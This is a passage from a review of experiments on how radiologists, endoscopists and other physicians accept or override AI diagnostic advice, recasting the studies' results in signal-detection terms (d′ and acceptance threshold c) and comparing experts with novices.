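*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the mammography experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. The tool was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. Using invented errors could have raised or lowered d′. Frequent errors could also have made readers warier than they would be at work, in which case their usual threshold is even more lenient than the table suggests.

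A related experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 mammography examinations, with wrong AI suggestions for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. If every incorrect rating made after a wrong suggestion followed the AI, d′ is 0.19 and c is −0.68, close to the values for the moderately experienced group above. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by a single category, so a hesitant reader usually had no category to choose between the AI's rating and the correct one.

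### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, on 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. The radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the commercial software mdbrain and once without it. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. The other ten had only correct marks.

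Three of the readers were residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. None of them knew how many scans had false marks. To build trust in the software, the researchers first showed them five sample cases with correct marks. Two senior neuroradiologists provided the answer key and agreed on every scan. Only one scan had been confirmed with digital subtraction angiography, the invasive gold-standard test.

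Readers rated each artery segment on a four-point scale from "certainly absent" to "certainly present", and said whether the patient needed a follow-up scan or angiography. The table compares their readings without and with the software. The first two columns cover only the segments with false marks, and the diagnostic rates are per patient.

| Group | "Certainly absent" (of 30) | Follow-ups recommended | Diagnostic sensitivity | Diagnostic specificity |
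|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 10 → 22 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 11 → 12 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 11 → 9 | 97% → 94% | 88% → 94% |

False marks clearly affected only the inexperienced readers, who became less sure that the marked segments were healthy and recommended more than twice as many follow-ups. They also gained the most from the software, missing about three in ten aneurysms without it and none with it. Their loss of diagnostic specificity was not statistically significant.

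A reader who moves from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" has become less confident but still rejects the mark, so the first column overstates how many false marks readers accepted. The diagnostic rates are a better measure. Every scan had a mark, so diagnosing an aneurysm was roughly equivalent to accepting the mark. If we treat them as equivalent, sensitivity with the software approximates H, and specificity approximates 1 − F. After the log-linear correction, d′ is about 2.5 and c about −0.9 for inexperienced readers, 2.5 and −0.5 for moderately experienced readers, and 2.9 and 0 for very experienced readers.

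On these figures, more and less experienced readers differed mainly in their threshold, whereas in the mammography experiment they differed mainly in discernment. With three readers per group, the differences in d′ are well within sampling error. The gap in c between the least and most experienced readers is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real. A mark may have helped the novices by showing them where to look, since their unaided diagnostic rates correspond to a task d′ of only about 1.4. They then judged the marked spots fairly well, but were more inclined than the neuroradiologists to accept the software's marks.

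False marks matter in practice because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which 2% of people have one, and software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. About 16% of all scans would then be false positives, and only about one flagged scan in ten would contain an aneurysm. The figure Kim and colleagues give for this share, 11.3% or one in nine, is the ratio of true to false positives.

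The experiment may also understate how often experienced radiologists act on false marks at work. Two readers said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that a positive AI finding unsettles referring doctors, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A radiologist in this position can correctly judge that a mark is probably false and still order a follow-up scan for fear of blame.

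Kim and colleagues did not test the effect of the software missing an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that the manufacturer had designed it to miss very little, and were not worried about this kind of error. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that suggests this error is a reason for concern. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, their median diagnostic sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, but it compared the same readers on the same cases.

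### Whether a low opinion of AI advice protects anyone

If doctors follow wrong advice because they think too highly of AI, those who think less of it should make fewer of these mistakes. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) provides a test of this. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with findings and a proposed diagnosis, which were wrong in two of the eight cases. The researchers labeled this advice as coming from an AI system in one condition and from an experienced radiologist in the other, but human experts had written all of it.

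The experiment avoids two weaknesses of the mammography study. The researchers randomly chose which X-rays came with wrong advice, so the same images appeared with both correct and wrong diagnoses. Participants also stated whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis. Anyone who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis counted as having rejected it, whatever they proposed instead, so a third category isn't a problem.

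Gaube and colleagues did not report H and F directly, but both can be calculated from their results. Of the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses, 28.3% accepted neither and 44.2% accepted one. F is therefore 27.5% plus half of 44.2%, or 49.6%, so the radiologists were right in 50.4% of the cases with wrong advice. Their accuracy was 40.1 percentage points higher when the advice was correct, so H is 90.5%. The same calculation gives an H of 75.3% and an F of 62.2% for the other doctors.

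| Group | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90.5% | 49.6% | 1.32 | −0.65 |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 75.3% | 62.2% | 0.37 | −0.50 |

These figures combine the two labels. The radiologists had much more discernment than the other doctors but were no more skeptical. Both groups leaned toward accepting the suggestions, the radiologists slightly more so.

The radiologists rated the quality of advice labeled as coming from an AI about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than identical advice labeled as coming from a human. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not detectably protect them when it was wrong. The study could have missed a small benefit, because the radiologists made only about 138 decisions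 on wrong advice under each label, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about 12 percentage points.

Distrusting a source in general is different from doubting a particular piece of its advice. The radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, compared with 0.4 points among the other doctors, and both groups were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. Many radiologists evidently noticed a problem with the advice but accepted the diagnosis anyway. This fits a d′ well above zero combined with a lenient threshold for accepting advice.

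The low opinion of AI may have been a reaction to the errors. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which all the advice was correct. Radiologists in that experiment rated AI and human advice about equally. Across both specialties, correct AI advice without annotations received an average rating of 5.28, compared with 4.96 in the first experiment, where some of the advice was wrong. Ratings of human advice barely differed between the two experiments. The two samples took part two years apart, so other differences between them could also explain the change.

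Doctors' existing opinions of AI may be correlated with other traits, such as experience, so a stronger test is to randomly assign doctors to information meant to influence their opinions. In the second part of their mammography study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to watch a video about the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI, a positive video, a mixed one or none. The negative video did little to stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions.

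In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, by contrast, second readers who were given a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human. The readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, so they may simply have had a stricter threshold for accepting AI opinions. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognize than human ones.

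Gaube and colleagues also classified individual radiologists, calling the 27.5% who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and the 28.3% who accepted neither "critical". None of the traits they measured predicted who was susceptible. But with only two wrong diagnoses per person, these labels mean very little. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would accept both and 25% would accept neither, close to the observed figures. The experiment gives a useful estimate for radiologists as a group, but it can't identify which ones need more training.

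### Why the most experienced readers fared differently

In all three main experiments, the people with the least relevant training accepted the most wrong output, but the results for the most highly trained readers differed. Kim and colleagues' neuroradiologists were as sure as before that falsely marked segments were healthy, while very experienced mammogram readers got fewer than half of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Years of practice do not explain this difference, because the three neuroradiologists had worked in radiology for 8, 9 and 18 years, which is less on average than the mammogram readers' 15.2 years.

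A more likely reason is how well the readers could do the task unaided. Without the software, the neuroradiologists found 97% of the aneurysm cases and correctly cleared 88% of the healthy ones. The very experienced mammogram readers chose the right category only 82% of the time even when the AI suggested it. A reader who is already sure of the answer has little reason to defer to the AI. AuntMinnie reports that the inexperienced mammogram readers were less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups. Among Kim and colleagues' readers, those with more neuroradiology experience gave fewer uncertain ratings. If so, experts resist wrong output mainly because they can read the image themselves, and they may have no special skill at judging an AI.

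The AI's output is also easier to check on the brain scans than on the mammograms. A neuroradiologist can look at the marked spot on an artery and recognize a harmless loop. But a BI-RADS category sums up a judgment about the whole breast, and no single spot on the image shows that the right answer is 3 and not 4. This could also explain why even inexperienced readers of brain scans rejected about two-thirds of the false marks, while inexperienced mammogram readers rejected as few as a fifth of the wrong categories.

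Haste is a less convincing explanation. All three groups in the aneurysm experiment read faster with the software, but the very experienced readers did not become more likely to accept false marks, even though their average time fell from 154 to 118 seconds per scan.

No experiment has separated these explanations, and the contrast itself rests on only eight very experienced readers across the two studies. With three neuroradiologists rating ten false marks each, a real shift of a few ratings could have gone unnoticed, so their results don't show that neuroradiologists are immune to wrong suggestions.

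## When the AI is right: experts who overrode correct advice

The radiologists in the mammography experiment gave wrong suggestions too much weight. In an experiment on chest X-rays, radiologists showed signs of giving correct advice too little weight, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

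The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model that uses only the image and gives a probability for each disease. The radiologists also gave a probability for each disease, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. For the answer key, five experienced chest specialists gave probabilities, and a disease counted as present if these averaged more than 50%.

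Judged against this key, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the key. Seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the key. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so each added useful information.

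The AI had no effect on average because its gains in some cases offset its losses in others. Predictions that put the probability of disease close to zero improved the radiologists' judgments, while predictions in the middle range made them worse. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the AI, and those who had been confident that a disease was absent did worse. Extra information should not make a person's judgments worse on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own knowledge.

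### Two errors in combining opinions

Their model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 30%, for example, is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence turns up when the disease is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each part a weight:

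log[p / (1 − p)] = b × log[P(a | disease, s) / P(a | no disease, s)] + d × log[q / (1 − q)]

Here q is the radiologist's probability without the AI, p is their probability with it, and a is the AI's prediction. The term s is the information the radiologist has already seen and takes into account when judging how much a adds. The weight d is unrelated to d′. For an ideal reader, b and d would equal 1 and s would include everything they had seen.

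Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the AI's prediction gets less weight than the radiologist's own judgment. Signal dependence neglect means leaving s empty, which treats the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's reading even though both come from the same X-ray. A shadow that raises one probability will usually raise the other.

If d is 1, automation neglect alone cannot make assistance harmful. For example, a radiologist might put the probability of disease at 30% and recommend follow-up above 33%. (The typical participant treated a needless follow-up as half as bad as a missed disease, which implies a cut-off of about one in three.) If the AI's prediction should quadruple the odds, the correct probability is 63%, but with b at 0.26 the radiologist only gets to 38%. Because 38% lies between 30% and 63%, an ideal reader would also cross any cut-off the radiologist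 crosses, so the radiologist either changes the decision correctly or leaves it as it was.

Signal dependence neglect can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have the disease and the AI's prediction for this patient is 30%. Taken alone, a prediction of twice the usual rate is evidence of disease, and the same weight of 0.26 raises the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 35%, which is over the cut-off. But the radiologist has already seen the shadow that raised the AI's figure. If the AI usually gives well over 30% when such a shadow is a real disease, a prediction of 30% is evidence against disease. With a likelihood ratio of 0.6, the radiologist's estimate should fall to 20%. The radiologist instead orders an unwarranted follow-up, which they would not have ordered without the AI.

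Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients both with and without the AI. The best-fitting model included both errors, with a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. It predicted that the AI would help in about a quarter of readings, and in those the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the key shrank by 0.095. In the remaining readings, where the model predicted harm or was ambiguous, the gap grew by 0.03 to 0.04. These losses were smaller but three times as common, so they canceled the gain.

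The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than these weights suggest. Radiologists' reported probabilities may not match real frequencies. For example, a disease they rate at 40% may be present only a quarter of the time. When the researchers corrected the unaided probabilities for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so by this estimate the radiologists gave the AI almost as much weight as their own judgment. The model with signal dependence neglect still fitted best. Because d was below 1 in both estimates, the guarantee that automation neglect is harmless does not strictly apply. With a d of 0.88, a radiologist who estimated a 30% probability would move to 32% even if the AI's prediction contained no information.

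How the AI compares with the radiologists also depends on the answer key. When the researchers used the consensus of the other participants as the key, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists. That key may favor the participants because they could share the same habits and mistakes. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance under either key.

### The two errors in terms of d′ and c

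The radiologists did not accept or reject the AI's predictions, so H and F cannot be calculated from the experiment, but the model implies a rule for accepting. If a radiologist uses a 50% probability threshold and the AI's evidence points the opposite way from their own, they will switch only if the AI's evidence is more than d/b times as strong on the logarithmic scale. This ratio is 1 for an ideal reader, 3.4 with weights of 0.26 and 0.88, and only 1.07 with the corrected weights.

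Automation neglect therefore works like a strict acceptance threshold. A lower b makes the radiologist reject more opposing advice, both correct and wrong, which raises c. Signal dependence neglect should mainly lower d′, because a radiologist who misjudges how much the AI's prediction adds will find it harder to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

This translation has limits. A prediction of 40% is neither correct nor wrong, so it doesn't fit in the table of four outcomes. A single c also describes these radiologists poorly, because they moved toward the AI's predictions and did worse when those predictions were uncertain. If a strict threshold had been their only fault, the AI would have helped them a little at every level of confidence. Urging them to trust the AI more would probably increase both the benefit from its confident predictions and the harm from its uncertain ones.

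### Doctors thinking aloud

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (2020), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novices and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Such comments can help show why a doctor rejects advice, which probabilities on a slider do not. The novices were medical students and physicians with up to a year of clinical experience. Each participant diagnosed one patient without advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The advice came from a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate.

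In the main group of 47 novices, 77% were right without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The diagnosis was a yes or no, so H is 90% and F is 45%, which gives a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.60. Someone who ignored the advice and got 77% of cases right would have a d′ of 1.45 and a c of 0. On these figures, the advice made the novices more accepting without adding discernment. The comparison is rough, because the standard error of d′ is about 0.33 and the cases without advice also lacked a table of lung measurements.

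Eight of these novices first made a wrong diagnosis and then saw correct advice. If everyone who already agreed with the AI kept their answer, four of the eight overrode it. Berger and colleagues' participants adopted correct opposing advice less often, only 34% of the time.

Jussupow and colleagues found several ways of overriding the AI:

- Some participants noticed the conflict and kept their diagnosis without looking at anything again.
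- Others returned to the scan and the measurements, but only to the evidence that had led to their diagnosis in the first place.
- Some looked for a reason why the AI had failed. One blamed a single lung-density value, although all the measurements pointed to the correct diagnosis.
- The most careful went back over the evidence for both diagnoses before deciding.

Any of these can lead an expert to reject wrong advice, but only the last gives correct advice a fair chance. The experienced radiologists, who averaged nine years of practice, ignored opposing advice more often than the novices did, even when it was correct. When opposing advice was wrong, they examined the evidence more thoroughly than the novices, but they also more often settled on a compromise diagnosis that fitted the AI's answer. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices', whether the advice was correct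 or wrong, though a sample of 12 could have revealed only a very large difference.

Ignoring the AI can also become routine. Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) studied radiologists who used AI tools in three hospital departments. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals in two of the departments found weighing the AI's recommendations so burdensome that they stopped using them in their final judgments. The paper's own experiment on personal finance decisions showed a milder form of this. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as the session went on, although all of it was appropriate.

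### The same result with two labels

Doctors who reject AI advice may doubt that particular advice or AI in general. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, separated these two kinds of doubt by giving the same evidence two labels. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge six imaginary patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. For some physicians the result came from a dipstick, a familiar rapid urine test, and for others it came from an AI tool. The researchers gave both the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%).

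Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 10.9 points, or 41% less, after an AI result. Of those who saw AI results, 34% largely ignored them, changing their estimates by less than 3 points for most of the patients, compared with 7% for the dipstick.

Huang and colleagues used the same kind of model as Agarwal and colleagues, with separate weights for positive and negative results. A positive result from a test this accurate should double the odds of infection, and a negative one should cut them to a third, so a physician who starts at 50% should move to 67% or 25%. With the estimated weights, physicians who saw the dipstick would move to 68% or 23%, and those who saw the AI's result would move to 65% or 35%. Physicians therefore underused the AI mainly when its result was negative. They were also 38% less likely to withdraw a planned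 antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick is good evidence against infection, but had no such rule for the AI.

The physicians also showed signal dependence neglect. In a later part of the experiment, they saw both the AI result and the dipstick result, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. These physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the two results were independent. Among low-risk patients with a positive AI result, adding a positive but redundant dipstick result almost doubled prescriptions.

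This experiment measures how readily physicians accept results from each source. It cannot measure discernment, because imaginary patients have no true diagnosis from which to calculate H or F. Since the stated accuracy was the same, the gap in acceptance amounts to a stricter threshold for AI.

Some of that strictness may be reasonable. The physicians knew the dipstick from practice but had to take the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy. The AI also drew on the patient's medical history, part of which the physicians had already seen, so its result should have counted for slightly less than the dipstick's. But few physicians probably reasoned this way, since they ignored a more obvious overlap when the researchers pointed it out.

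### Whether experts are more averse to algorithms

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice, even after learning that it is more accurate. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that doctors who supervise AI may make its results worse. One reason they gave is that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the claim without naming a supporting study. It also notes that two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

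The closest evidence is a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, it found that professional forecasters were less receptive to algorithms than laypeople were, and that their accuracy suffered. This supports the claim for forecasters but doesn't show that it holds for physicians. It also doesn't show whether the forecasters distrusted algorithms in particular, since people who feel competent tend to take less advice from anyone.

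The claim that physicians are especially averse to algorithms is plausible but unproven. To settle it, researchers would have to give experts and laypeople the same advice under both a human and an AI label. The Danish experiment and Gaube and colleagues' experiment both varied the label but tested only physicians. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

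### The case for overriding

A doctor may have good reason to reject advice that later turns out to be correct, such as information the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. CheXpert had no access to the patient's history, and the radiologists did better when they saw it, which confirms that it was useful. But the missing history doesn't explain why they failed to benefit from the AI, because the AI's predictions helped no more when the radiologists had only the X-ray.

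Legal responsibility is another reason, since a doctor who may have to answer for a missed disease has cause to reject an AI's finding that no disease is present. Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea, in which radiologists report their own probability or the AI's, whichever is higher. This model fitted the data worse than their main one, because radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a disease a very low probability. None of the Danish physicians mentioned liability when asked what they had considered. But Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual doctors responsible, and decisions in both experiments had no consequences for patients, so liability could matter much more at work.

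Advice without reasons is also harder to use. Danish physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to express skepticism about it or to complain that they couldn't see how it reached its result. A radiologist who sees only a probability can't tell whether the AI has found something new or is responding to the shadow they have already considered. But explaining the overlap may not be enough, since the Danish physicians still counted the dipstick twice after the researchers told them about it.

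### Telling a justified override from a reflex

A single override rarely shows whether the reviewer had a good reason, and even a good record of overrides can mislead. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI is right in 40 of them. A doctor who overrides the AI every time will be right 60% of the time without any discernment. A doctor who overrides only half of the outputs shows discernment if fewer than 40% of the overridden outputs were correct. If the share is 40%, the doctor did no better than picking which outputs to override at random.

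Other data can help to separate the two:

| What to record or vary | Justified overrides | Reflexive overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence, if it is reliable | Rarer when the AI is confident | About as common at every level |
| Information the AI lacks, given to only some reviewers | More accurate with the information | No more accurate |
| The label on equally accurate advice | No effect | More common under the AI label |
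| What the reviewer examines after seeing the output | Evidence for both answers | Nothing, or only evidence for their own answer |

The reviewer's confidence is much less useful. In Jussupow and colleagues' study, participants who explained away the AI's advice were as confident in their diagnoses as those who weighed both possibilities.

Hospital records are also incomplete because a patient may never have the test that would show whether the doctor was right to override an AI's finding of possible cancer. An analysis that includes only patients with a confirmed diagnosis will miss many of the overrides that matter most. A hospital can fill this gap by having independent experts reread a random sample of all disagreements, including those where the doctor ordered no further tests.

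## Comparing experts with novices in medical imaging

Wolczynski and colleagues summarize the usual view that experts reject too much AI advice and novices accept too much. Expertise could produce this difference just by making reviewers stricter, but it could also improve how well they read the case, judge the AI's output, or adjust their threshold to each case. Each of these effects would show up differently in the results.

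| What expertise might change | Result that would show it |
|---|---|
| Task d′ | Experts tell disease from health better without AI |
| Discernment about the AI | In disagreements, experts accept more correct outputs, fewer wrong ones, or both |
| Acceptance threshold | Experts accept fewer (or more) outputs of both kinds |
| Case-by-case adjustment | Experts accept more when the AI is likely to be right and they are likely to be wrong |

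Experts tend to have a higher task d′. In *Temporal Characteristics of Radiologists' and Novices' Lesion Detection in Viewing Medical Images*, radiologists scored 2.81 and novices 1.86 at spotting lesions in a rapid sequence of CT images. Experience may also make the threshold for judging a case more stable. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical specialists and novices looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% and participants received feedback, the specialists' threshold moved less than the novices'. Neither experiment involved AI, so they don't show how well experts judge an AI's output.

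Reviewers who adjust their trust to how confident the AI sounds can seem able to check its work even when they can't. Suppose an AI gives 50 steady answers, of which 45 are correct, and 50 hesitant ones, of which 35 are correct. A reviewer who never looks at the cases accepts 85% of the steady answers and 40% of the hesitant ones. This reviewer accepts 65% of all correct answers (H) and 51% of all wrong ones (F), which gives a d′ of 0.36. Within each kind of answer, however, the reviewer's d′ is zero. A tester can separate the two abilities by calculating H and F at each level of the AI's apparent confidence.

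### Endoscopists and their confidence in the AI

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues tested both abilities with the colonoscopy experiment whose data Berger and colleagues later reanalyzed. Twenty-one endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, judged whether the lesion in each video clip was an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Ten were experts, who had practiced colonoscopy for at least five years and had experience diagnosing lesions by sight. The other 11 had each performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies.

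The endoscopists followed correct advice more than wrong advice. When the AI was correct, its advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48. When it was wrong, its advice multiplied their odds of a wrong diagnosis by 1.85. For example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 93% of the time with correct advice and 68% with wrong advice.

The endoscopists' overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with AI assistance. Reverberi and colleagues conclude that the assisted endoscopists beat both the unaided endoscopists and the AI alone, but the comparison with the AI depends on how the lesions for which it gave no clear answer are counted. The AI's accuracy is about 85% if those lesions are left out. If they are counted as errors, it is 72.9% when endoscopists interpret the AI's changing display and 79.3% when a computer program does. Counting them as errors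 is fairer because the endoscopists' 80.2% covers all the lesions. On that basis, the assisted endoscopists were ahead by about 1 to 7 percentage points.

The results for experts and non-experts differed mainly when the AI was wrong.

| Effect of advice on the odds of a correct diagnosis | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| All lesions | × 1.15 | × 1.61 |
| AI correct | × 3.22 | × 3.65 |
| AI wrong | × 0.45 | × 0.63 |

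Dividing the logarithm of an odds ratio by about 1.7 puts it roughly on the z scale. On this conversion, the advice made both groups more accepting by a similar amount, lowering c by about 0.6 for experts and 0.5 for non-experts. It raised d′ over all outputs by only about 0.2 for experts and 0.5 for non-experts. These gains are relative to what each group's own diagnoses would have achieved, so the experts could still have had the higher d′ overall.

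Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being cautious. Experts were more likely than non-experts to accept a wrong "adenoma" from the AI. That mistake leads to an unnecessary removal, whereas a missed adenoma may become cancer. With AI, the experts' diagnostic sensitivity rose but their diagnostic specificity did not, while non-experts improved on both. If this explanation is right, the experts' higher F reflects how they weighed the two kinds of mistake and is weak evidence about their ability to recognize bad advice.

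The endoscopists also rated their confidence in each diagnosis and how confident the AI seemed. The AI displayed no confidence score, so they judged its confidence by how steadily it showed the same diagnosis and how often it showed no diagnosis. The last two columns cover the roughly 1,500 cases where an endoscopist's unaided diagnosis conflicted with the AI's.

| Confidence rating | Endoscopist correct, unaided | AI correct | Switched to the AI's answer, by own confidence | Switched to the AI's answer, by AI's apparent confidence |
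|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 67% | 70% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 86% | 67% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 91% | 60% | 89% |

Both kinds of rating predicted accuracy for experts and non-experts alike. Reverberi and colleagues describe the endoscopists as combining the two opinions in a roughly Bayesian way, giving more weight to whichever seemed more reliable. But the AI's apparent confidence changed how often they switched by about 60 percentage points, while their own confidence changed it by at most 14. Even endoscopists who had been very confident switched 60% of the time.

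The timing of the ratings could explain part of this. The endoscopists rated their own confidence at least two weeks before they saw the AI's advice, and it may have changed by then. They rated the AI's confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis, so some may have called the AI hesitant because they had disagreed with it. Their ratings of the AI's confidence were still informative, since the AI was right more often when it seemed confident.

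### Two more endoscopy experiments

Endoscopists were much less willing to switch in an experiment by van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues (2024), *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*. The 23 participants diagnosed 60 polyps and saw the AI's prediction immediately after each diagnosis. They followed the AI in 36.5% of disagreements, compared with about 69% in Reverberi and colleagues' experiment. People may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. The gap was longer in the earlier experiment, so some of its apparent switches were probably inconsistent answers.

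Van der Zander and colleagues call a response appropriate if the endoscopist followed correct advice or disregarded wrong advice. Endoscopists did so in 48.7% of disagreements with the AI, and their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. If they changed their diagnoses only when the AI disagreed, these figures imply that the AI was right in about 71% of disagreements, and that they accepted about 40% of its correct predictions and 29% of its wrong ones in those cases. That gives a d′ of 0.3 and a c of 0.4. The endoscopists had a little discernment, but would have done better by always following the AI.

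Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, compared 4 experts with 18 non-experts. Participants looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. The published counts give both rates for each group:

| Group | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80.8% | 66.7% | 0.44 | −0.65 |
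| Non-experts | 81.4% | 63.4% | 0.55 | −0.62 |

The groups were almost identical, but Roser and colleagues suggest that experts were prone to algorithm aversion, partly because they more often abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. This happened only 5 times among experts and 6 times among non-experts, and someone who does this may simply have had second thoughts about the case.

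The non-experts gained more from correct advice. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, they switched 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the experts. Before seeing the AI's prediction, the experts were only slightly more accurate (71% of cases, versus 68% for the non-experts), so their higher confidence was a poor guide to how much better they were at the task.

### Mammogram readers in Singapore

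*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows larger differences in skill. Four consultants, four senior residents and nine junior residents at a hospital in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read all the mammograms without AI and then, after a month's break, with software that highlighted suspicious areas and gave each a risk score.

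The software raised the residents' diagnostic sensitivity significantly but not the consultants'. Goh and colleagues did not calculate how well the readers judged the AI, but this can be calculated from their counts of disagreements. The consultants made 2,000 assisted readings, of which 322 were wrong. In 174 of these they had contradicted a correct AI, so in the other 148 they had agreed with a wrong one. They correctly contradicted the AI in another 145 readings, so the AI was wrong in 293 readings, or about 73 of the 500 cases. The residents' figures give almost the same number, and the table uses 74.

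| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic sensitivity | 68.5% → 70.5% | 55.4% → 64.1% | 56.9% → 61.6% |
| Diagnostic specificity | 96.0% → 97.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 94.6% → 96.3% |
| Task d′ | 2.23 → 2.42 | 1.97 → 2.20 | 1.78 → 2.08 |
| H, with AI | 89.8% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| F, with AI | 51.0% | 52.0% | 58.3% |
| d′ for the AI's output | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
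| c for the AI's output | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.63 |

More senior readers had more discernment but about the same threshold. Radiologists differed from other doctors in the same way in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, and Benk and Miller found that task knowledge raised d′ without changing c. However, these figures cover all outputs, so the consultants' advantage may come entirely from reading mammograms better.

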